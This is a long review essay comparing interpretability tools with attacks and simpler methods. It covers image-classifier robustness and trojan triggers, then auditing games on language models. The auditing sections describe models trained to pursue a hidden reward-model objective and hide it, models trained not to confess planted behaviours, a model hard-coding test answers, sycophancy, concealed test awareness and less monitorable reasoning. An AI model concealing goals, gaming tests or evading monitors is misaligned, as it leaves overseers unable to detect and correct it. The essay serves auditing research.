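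Anthropic is also concerned that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less. Besides the evidence from Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites a report from OpenAI that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In DeepMind's experiment with Gemini, the researchers could stop after reading the model's reasoning because its confusion appeared there. If a later model behaved the same way but left the confusion out of its reasoning, researchers could no longer explain the behaviour just by reading the reasoning.

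Like Casper, all three groups want tools to be shown useful on problems outside interpretability. But each still treats interpretability as a distinct activity, for different reasons. Google DeepMind wants to make good use of its researchers' particular skills, and Orgad and colleagues distinguish explaining a model from the actions that follow. Lindsey's reason is the hardest to reconcile with fungibility, because it depends on black-box methods becoming worse substitutes for white-box ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated Claude Opus 4.6's activations into sentences, they found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its answers did not reveal this. Training did not directly reward their translation tool for being faithful to the model's computation, so they checked its findings with independent methods.

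## Do attacks and interpretations reveal the same things?

Casper's case for treating tools as interchangeable would be stronger if attacks and interpretations revealed the same things about a model. The ninth essay of *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* calls the study of the two "inseparable". In Casper's view, networks that are hard to fool tend to be easy to interpret, and vice versa. People can also use an interpretation to design an attack, or use an attack to learn what a network responds to. Nearly all the evidence for these links comes from image classifiers, and much of it is several years old.

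### Robust networks and readable ones

A network is robust if small changes to its inputs rarely change its answers. Engineers often make networks more robust through adversarial training. A program alters each training image, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's error as much as it can, and the network then learns from the altered image with the correct label.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary networks with robust ones, which had been through adversarial training. With an ordinary network, they could alter a photograph almost invisibly and give it nearly the same activations, just before the output, as a photograph of something completely different. With a robust network, they had to change the first photograph until it resembled the second. They also tried feature visualisation, which generates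 an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The images often looked meaningless for ordinary networks but showed recognisable things for robust ones. They supported the first finding with measurements, but the second only with sample images.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether such pictures help people. Participants saw examples of images that activated part of a network strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The researchers collected over 130,000 answers about nine models. When the examples were generated images, people did significantly better with a robust network than with an ordinary one of the same design. They did much better still when the examples were real photographs, scoring about 80% on every model, compared with 50%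 for guessing, and most differences between models were not significant. Adversarial training therefore made the generated images more useful, but did not clearly make the network's parts easier to understand.

Working in the other direction, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to have small gradients:

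minimise error + λ × (size of the error's gradient with respect to the input)²

On pictures of digits and letters, these networks resisted attacks designed against other networks, and their gradients produced clearer saliency maps. They still seemed vulnerable to attacks that used the networks' own gradients. But the successful attacks often changed a digit into one that a person might also misread, and the 11 people in a pilot study rated the resulting mistakes as more legitimate.

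The researchers changed how they trained the networks and observed the effect, so these results are more than correlations. But part of the link follows from the mathematics, since a basic saliency map and a basic attack use the same gradient. Suppose a classifier's score is a sum over 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. That could easily change the classifier's answer, although nobody would notice the change to the image. A map of the weights would look like random speckle. Shrinking the weights on unimportant pixels would weaken the attack and clean up the map.

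Even so, a saliency map and an attack can reveal different things. Ross and Doshi-Velez warn that methods such as Integrated Gradients, which smooth the map, may hide a model's sensitivity to background pixels. An attacker can still use those pixels. Casper also considers the evidence from robust networks inconclusive about why attacks work, because robustness and readability might both be side effects of training that prevents overfitting.

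### Useful patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial attacks work because training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these patterns are easy to disturb, so an attacker can change the classifier's answer without visibly changing the picture.

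They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. Let the label *y* be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. Then a feature is

- *useful* if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the right label
- *robust* if that average stays above zero after an attacker has altered every image, within a fixed limit, to make it as low as possible.

For example, suppose ear shape has an average of 0.6 and the attacker can reduce it by only 0.1, to 0.5, so it still points to the right animal. A faint texture might have a higher average of 0.8, but if the attacker can reduce it by 1.0, to −0.2, it points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training favours the texture because it is the better predictor on unaltered images.

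To find out whether real attacks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on labelled photographs.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image and alter the image very slightly until the classifier reports that class.
3. Relabel the image with the wrong class. A picture that plainly shows a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network, from scratch, on only these images and labels.
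5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new network would have nothing useful to learn from them. The researchers tried two ways of choosing the wrong class, on two collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and a simplified version of the much larger ImageNet. The new networks did far better than guessing, which would give 10% on CIFAR-10:

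| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class that depends on the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row has the lowest numbers but is the strongest evidence. In that version every dog might be labelled "frog", so a network that learned what dogs look like would call ordinary dogs frogs and be wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore have come from the alterations. The random version gives less clear evidence, because an alteration towards "cat" might add a faint trace of something people could see. Goh (2019) calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy.

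Ilyas and colleagues also built training images that kept only the features a robust network used, and found that ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. The weakness therefore comes partly from the data. Different networks may learn the same fragile patterns, which could explain why an attack on one often fools another. When the researchers trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the designs that learned most from them were also the ones the original attacks fooled most often.

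### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can work without using such patterns. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on the same task and searched for alterations that would fool the target network but leave those ten giving the right answer. The search therefore avoided patterns that networks tend to share. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, always moving each image to the next class in the list:

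| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on the relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The 2.5% accuracy is below chance because the network learned from the visible objects and their wrong labels, so it gave the next class in the list 75.9% of the time. Even with the standard attack, the network gave the next class more often (40.4%) than the right one (23.7%). The corresponding accuracy in the original experiment was 43.7%. How much a network can learn from an attack therefore depends on how researchers make the attack.

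The other kind of weakness can come from memorising wrong labels, as a toy example shows. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. The images contain no subtle pattern to exploit, and a simple classifier could withstand very large changes to them. After one pass through the data, the network was robust too. But as it memorised the wrong labels, it became so fragile that a change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are about 2 apart, flipped its answer on almost every test image.

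Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all attacks exploit useful features, only that enough do for the problem to remain after engineers fix the bugs. Casper agrees that both kinds of attack exist but thinks useful features matter more, because researchers find attacks that don't use them only when they add a special term to the search. This is a good reason to think that *standard* attacks mostly exploit useful features, but it is weaker evidence about which weakness is more common in networks, because the results depend on what the search is designed to find. Researchers were still studying the distinction in 2026, when *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposed a way to measure how much an attack uses fragile but predictive features.

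### Superposition as an explanation

Attacks might also work because networks store concepts in overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave early evidence for this. When concepts overlap, the network's reading of one concept includes a little of the others:

reading of "cat" = strength of "cat" + the sum, over other concepts, of strength × overlap with "cat"

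Suppose 100 other concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.05. An ordinary image might contain three of them at full strength, which adds only 0.15 to the "cat" reading. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.2 adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1.0, as much as a cat would. Natural images would almost never contain that combination, so training does little to protect the network against it.

Casper objected that a network that learns more concepts might be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more concepts to work with, whether or not those concepts overlap. Casper also thought that the measure of superposition was unreliable, because in many networks multiplying a layer's weights by a constant would change the measure without changing the network's answers. A reader replied that this isn't possible in the toy model that Elhage and colleagues studied, but agreed that the measure would not carry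 over to other models.

Casper's main objection was that other researchers had found deep, narrow networks to be more robust than shallow, wide ones. If narrow layers have to pack information more tightly, superposition should make the deep, narrow networks less robust. In a separate comment, a reader questioned whether narrow layers do have to pack information more tightly, since two networks with the same number of neurons and the same concepts might have similar amounts of superposition whatever their shape. Casper answered that a thin layer must still hold more information per neuron. They did not settle the question, which depends on whether superposition is a property of a layer or of a whole network.

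Newer experiments manipulate superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to represent 100 features with 20 neurons (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, 2025). Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody can yet change superposition directly in a real image classifier, so in those models they could test only whether adversarial training reduces it. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust classifiers more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, although they could think of no other explanation for it.

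Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues come closer to answering Casper's first objection in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). In toy classifiers, they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between classes. Attacks found by a standard program closely matched these calculations, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 out of 1. When a network had enough room to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. This suggests that overlap matters, as well as the number of things a network has learned.

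The results for real images were more mixed. In one example, the researchers attacked a classifier to make it call a truck a car. The attack also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. Across many attacks on networks that had to represent ten classes in two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions, it fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

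The two explanations are compatible, because superposition describes how a network stores patterns, and those patterns may include ones that people can't see. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because the alterations contain overlapping traces of useful features.

### What a readable explanation leaves out

If an attack works through overlap, researchers may be able to describe it in ordinary words, such as "this change slightly weakens the network's signal for horse and slightly strengthens its signal for ship". An attack that works through a useful pattern nobody recognises may be impossible to describe this way. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as models rely on these patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

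If the lender replaced its formula with a network, the network might learn to use a complicated relation between the digits of an applicant's phone number and the second at which they pressed "submit", because it predicts repayment slightly but reliably. An attacker could then turn a refusal into an approval by changing one digit. An explanation that mentioned only income, missed payments and district would be easy to read but would leave out why the decision changed.

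The attack would not supply that reason either. It would prove that the decision can depend on the digit, but not show how or how often it does. In this respect attacks and interpretations complement each other. A successful attack can show engineers that their explanation is incomplete, and they may then need to examine the network's internals to find what is missing.

The conclusion of Ilyas and colleagues is also too strong if "meaningful" covers more than familiar concepts. Researchers could locate the relation in the network, write it as an equation and predict what would happen if they removed it. That would be a faithful mechanistic explanation, even if nobody could say what the relation had to do with repaying a loan. If nobody ever could, the relation would be an example of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an alien concept.

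It is also unclear how alien the patterns in images are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did much better than chance on most of the images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that the fragile patterns are often small pieces entangled with larger patterns that people do recognise. If so, a description in terms of the larger pattern would be incomplete but not completely wrong.

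### Attacks that people can read

Attackers can also limit their changes to things that people recognise. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, did this by altering the internal activations of an image generator, so that the changes appeared as visible objects or textures instead of scattered pixels. From the resulting images, they guessed which things the classifier wrongly associated with a class. They tested each guess by pasting one ordinary photograph into another (a "copy/paste" attack) and checking whether the classifier made the predicted mistake.

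Copy/paste attacks are a good test of any interpretation because an attack based on it can fail. In one case, researchers predicted that certain patches would make a classifier label traffic lights as flies, and the patches didn't work. By 2023, the nine known successes against ImageNet classifiers came from three papers. Some of the attackers got their ideas from feature visualisation or from methods that label neurons, but they also relied on human trial and error. Someone who tries enough pictures may find one that works even if the interpretation is wrong, so a list of successes is weak evidence without a count of the failures.

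*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) automated the search. Its program, SNAFUE, generates artificial patches that fool the classifier. It then searches about 265,000 pieces of natural images for those that produce the activations most similar to the patches' and tests the best 300. SNAFUE found successful attacks for all nine known cases, often using pictures similar to those people had used. It also found new associations that are easy to put into words. For example, a picture of a cat could make the classifier call a photocopier a printer, and a picture of young children could make it call a tandem bicycle a tricycle.

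People can understand what such attacks reveal about the classifier without understanding how it works, although SNAFUE itself needs access to activations. But when Casper and colleagues tried to make clothing look like vehicles and other traffic objects to the classifier, only 1 of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the images. The artificial patches usually met that threshold, so the classifier had weaknesses that the natural patches mostly missed.

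### Finding planted triggers

In the same paper, Casper and colleagues tested interpretability tools on a task with a known answer. They planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier by altering or relabelling a small share of its training images, then checked which tools helped people find the triggers.

| Type of trojan | What sets it off | Triggers | How often the trigger works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
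| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in a certain texture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31% to 43% |

Some triggers worked on any image, so the model could label a photograph containing a fork as "cicada". Others worked on only one class, such as a green star that made the model label wallets as orangutans.

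The researchers tested sixteen feature attribution methods on the easiest version of the task. They gave each method images that already contained a patch and measured how well its map matched the patch's true position. They compared the results with those of a simple edge detector, which highlights outlines without using the classifier. Only occlusion, which covers one area of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including LIME, did modestly better than it on average, and the rest, including Integrated Gradients, did not. An engineer looking for an unknown trojan would be in a worse position, because these methods can't highlight a trigger unless they are given an image that contains it.

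Feature synthesis tools don't need such an image, because they generate pictures that push the classifier towards a chosen output. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two of their own, including SNAFUE. They showed each tool's ten best pictures for each trojan to 100 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. People scored no higher than 50% overall with any tool, and no tool was generally effective for the style trojans. If everyone who didn't recognise a trigger guessed at random, a score of 50% would mean only about 43% had recognised it.

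SNAFUE and the two tools based on feature-level attacks were among the best. One form of feature visualisation, which generated images for the classifier's output, also did well. Generating images for neurons inside the network was less helpful, perhaps because the network recognises a trigger through many neurons at once. People who saw the pictures from all nine tools together did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

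This is the best evidence here that attacks can be used to interpret models, because the attack-based tools were compared with others on the same task. But these attacks are similar to feature visualisation. Both search for an input that produces a chosen activation or output, and they differ mainly in what kinds of picture they allow. The results therefore support Casper's claim that attacks and interpretation are closely connected, but they don't show that attacks can replace methods that work differently, such as tracing a computation through the network.

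The task was also easier than a real investigation in some ways. The researchers specified which wrong output the tools should look for, and people chose from a short list that always included the answer. Trojans also tend to be unusually strong associations, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, so ordinary bugs may be harder to find. They caution that a tool that fails their test may still be valuable, because the test used only 12 trojans and one kind of survey.

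### Language models

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B has to score more than 128,000 possible tokens using only 4,096 activations, so the directions for different tokens must overlap. They must overlap even if most of the model's neurons have one main job, as Cammarata's results suggest for another language model. But Stevinson and colleagues ran their attacks only on toy networks and image classifiers, so they did not show that attackers exploit the overlap in language models.

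The comparison is also harder with text. The image experiments depend on changes too small to notice, but people can see when a word has changed, so researchers can't simply repeat those experiments. The benchmark is easier to adapt because an auditing game on a language model is a very similar test.

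## Do interpretability tools beat simpler methods?

The trojan benchmark for image classifiers ranked tools by how well they helped people find something researchers had planted. An auditing game does the same for language models. Only the organisers know which behaviour they planted, so they can measure a tool's uplift, which is how much better an auditor does with the tool than without it. They can also compare an auditor who has a white-box tool with one who has only a chat window.

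### A hidden motive and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from reward models. Developers use a reward model during training to score a language model's answers in place of human raters, and a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the target, describe how its makers trained it:

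1. They made up an academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, listing 52 biases that all reward models share. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model on invented documents about this paper, so that it learned the biases as facts.
3. They trained it to act on 47 of the biases in conversation and to conceal that it was doing so.

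Marks and colleagues found that the model also did other things it had learned to associate with high scores from reward models, although its training had never rewarded them. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting those scores, as well as 47 specific habits. An auditor who noticed the chocolate still had to identify that objective to win.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of the training data.

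The game shows that such an audit can succeed, but it is weak evidence for any one tool. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from its failure which of them mattered. Later work suggests it was the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents played the same game. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the fake paper. The successful autoencoder may have served mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text.

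### One added tool at a time

Human teams are scarce, and none can repeat an audit after learning the answer. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues instead ran an AI agent thousands of times. Its targets were 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictitious assistant. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

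The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. Some models learned it from 40,000 documents describing made-up tests in which the assistant had behaved that way, and others from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gave 56 models.

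The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It could always give instructions to the target and hold conversations with it, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model checked whether any matched the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 on each target.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box:

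| Tool added to chat | How it works | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text completion, with a helper | The target continues a piece of plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The target writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The target must continue a reply whose first words someone else has chosen | 51.6% |
| The same three, without a helper | The agent has to write every prompt itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |

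The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without it, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat. These tools are simple in that they need only inputs and outputs, but they take a lot of computation because they rely heavily on a second model. The 25,000-token limit did not count what the tools returned, so part of their advantage may come from extra computation.

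The five white-box tools included a sparse autoencoder and two kinds of steering. Another was the logit lens, which shows what word a model would predict if its computation stopped partway. The last was an activation oracle, a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How much these tools helped depended on how the target had been trained:

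| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of adding a white-box tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Hardly any change, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

These averages combine very different tools. On the models in the top row, steering the target towards honesty lowered success by about 11 points, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and a form of steering based on confessions did best. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any class of model.

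The interpretability tools still helped in particular cases. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It found it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. Each class contains only 14 models, so the oracle's gain over chat alone on this one model added almost six percentage points to its average for the class. A different choice of behaviours could have changed the comparison noticeably.

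Text completion, the best black-box tool, also had an advantage that it might not have elsewhere, because some of the models had been trained on thousands of documents about their own behaviour. Such a model will readily produce more of these documents when asked to continue one. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two classes of model trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On the hardest class, which combined conversations with stronger training against confession, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

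### From a clue to an answer

An extra tool can make an agent worse, even though the agent is free to ignore it. Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this check often failed to help the agent find the behaviour, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When the agent could choose the target's opening words, it often chose ones the target would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing new.

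In other runs, the tool gave the agent false leads. A model steered towards honesty often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent investigated those. Something similar happened with Petri, an auditing program in which one language model invents scenarios to test another. Agents that read summaries of Petri's results questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Agents with the summaries found the models that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they found the models with strong concerns about animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

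The agent also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder gave a good clue by finding features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent made the same kind of mistake with black-box tools. Another model became much peppier as a conversation went on, and although the Petri summaries described this directly, the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

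This gap matters when ranking tools, because a benchmark score depends on the tool, the agent using it and the agent's instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the instructions can matter. The study used Petri to test whether coding agents would take unintended shortcuts on impossible tasks, and scored the behaviour from 1 to 10. In one combination of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. Most of the increase remained when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract, so the target's past behaviour seems to explain little of it. In two combinations, giving the auditor an unrelated codebase as inspiration lowered the average score, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. The target stayed the same in each comparison. Each average came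 from only about 20 runs, and neither the records nor the codebase had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours in the study, but these changes are probably larger than most differences between tools.

### Turning activations into sentences

One way to narrow the gap is to make a white-box tool's output easier to use. The natural-language autoencoder, the tool that helped Anthropic explain Claude's answers in Russian, returns ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models. One turns a list of activations into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to make the rebuilt list as accurate as possible, and measure their success like this:

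share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The pairs in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8. The formula does not reward readable descriptions, so the researchers first train both models on summaries Claude wrote, then limit how far later training can change the models.

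Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of the tool on the same hidden motive that the four human teams had investigated, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Auditors with the tool won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without it won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the tool on the reply, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

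Here a white-box tool beat simpler methods, in the situation in which the fourth human team failed. The tool's own training data did not include the fake paper either, so it wasn't just retrieving documents from that data. But its makers started it from a copy of the target, which had been trained on text about the paper, and the tool seems to have learned to extract that knowledge.

The auditors also had help that they might not have with an unfamiliar model. The researchers applied the tool at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Versions trained for a later layer produced descriptions that mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old rules gave it too little. Two of them checked the new rules against 22 reports they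 had graded by hand. The correction was sensible, but it favours tools of this kind. Even with these advantages, the auditors failed in more than 85% of runs, and the tool did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

When auditors could search the training data, a simpler method sometimes did as well as the natural-language autoencoder. The autoencoder raised the success rate of auditors who had all of the data. But auditors who had only the data from the first stage of training did better than those who had all of it, who tended to search the later stages because they expected misbehaviour to come from there. Those with only the first-stage data searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the fake paper almost at once, and the autoencoder gave them no further benefit. A keyword search can therefore work very well if the evidence is in the data and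 the auditor looks in the right part of it.

The tool has stood out more from simpler methods in detecting whether a model thinks it is being tested. The simple method is to read what the model writes. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, Anthropic found signs of such awareness in the model's activations on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The tool flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the models had written nothing to suggest awareness. Nobody can check these figures against what a model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. The measured awareness generally fell, as it should if the tool is measuring something real. They accept that asking the model afterwards might also work, though the model could lie or reason its way to a new suspicion.

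In a test that gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, the simpler method of reading Claude's written reasoning revealed its suspicions more often than the tool did. The researchers had run the tool on only 50 tokens from each transcript, so it usually missed the relevant passage. Running it on every token would take a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation. The descriptions also contain invented details. For example, one wrongly included the words "Wearing my white jacket" as part of a text. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring tokens.

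### Behaviour that nobody planted

Auditors of real models mostly want to explain behaviour that nobody put there on purpose. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a test from such behaviour in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). Their program, CHIVE, gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looks for surprising responses. An AI investigator then makes various edits to each prompt that produced one and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

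In one example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = (a random number from 0 up to 1 × max, rounded down) + min

With the values 10 and 2, the part in brackets gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The investigator suspected that the variable names "max" and "min" were the cause, because they suggest the top and bottom of a range, and changed them to "a" and "b" without changing the calculation. The mistake then appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also produced the mistake, while neutral names suppressed it.

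This is the same kind of experiment as resubmitting a loan application with only the district changed. It supports a causal explanation without access to the model's internals. A complete investigation costs $1 to $2 in investigator model fees.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether interpretability tools help someone predict such results. They turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. For example, renaming Gemma's parameters changed the rate from 87% to 3%, so the claim about that edit counts as true. They discarded experiments with changes in between because small samples are noisy. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, the difference between two sets of 30 responses has a standard error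 of about 13 points, so a measured change of 30 could easily have come out as 20 or 40. The false claims were plausible, because they came from ideas that the investigator had thought worth testing.

A second AI agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, but none of these tools helped. The agent was scored on how often it gave a higher probability to a true claim than to a false one. On Gemma, adding a tool changed this score by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points across all the settings tried, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same for a second target model, and when models from OpenAI or Google made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the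 instructions and settings for each tool, also without success.

The people who ran this test had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail, since Karvonen led the work that introduced activation oracles and three co-authors helped create the natural-language autoencoder.

The agent did use the tools' output, which improved about as many of its answers as it made worse. The output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but almost never how the two were connected. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit mattered. A description that mentions "max" and "range" near the mistake adds little for an agent that can already read both words in the conversation.

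CHIVE only tests tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that intervene, such as steering, because the right answer for each claim comes from an intervention. An agent that could edit the prompt would just run that experiment, and one that could edit the activations could come close to doing so. This keeps the test fair but leaves out the methods best suited to questions about causes. It also means nobody knows how well a perfect activation-reading tool could do, since some results may be impossible to predict without making the edit.

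These tools might be mainly useful for suggesting explanations that others can then test, but Karvonen and colleagues found that language models could often guess the explanations without them. They took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, including Claude's replies in Russian. They described each behaviour to older Claude models, whose training had ended before the cases were published, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the Russian replies, Claude Opus 4.1 put faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts. This doesn't make the tool useless, since an engineer would still have to choose between the guesses, but the tools gave no uplift in choosing between explanations.

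### Steering and single neurons

Tools that intervene have their own simple rival, which is to tell the model what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *AxBench*, using two small versions of Google's Gemma 2. In the steering test, a method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it still followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

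score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method gets no credit for making the model talk about bridges when the user wanted a recipe.

Prompting did best, followed by training the model further. The paper also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text, and methods that use activations did best. One of the leaders was a very simple method that subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive in either test. Potts, who co-wrote the paper, defended interpretability research against its sceptics later that year.

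AxBench sets a task that suits prompting, because models are good at mentioning things when asked. Prompting was less suitable for the alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, since telling a model that it isn't being tested might well make it more suspicious. The steering Anthropic used there was also simple, so both results favour simple tools over sparse autoencoders, but only AxBench favours prompting over changing the activations.

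Single neurons may offer an even simpler white-box tool, since they need no training beyond the model's own. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are sparse, that people can describe them concisely, and that their activity is predictable. These properties would make neurons easier to work with, but they do not show that neurons are better than other tools at any particular task.

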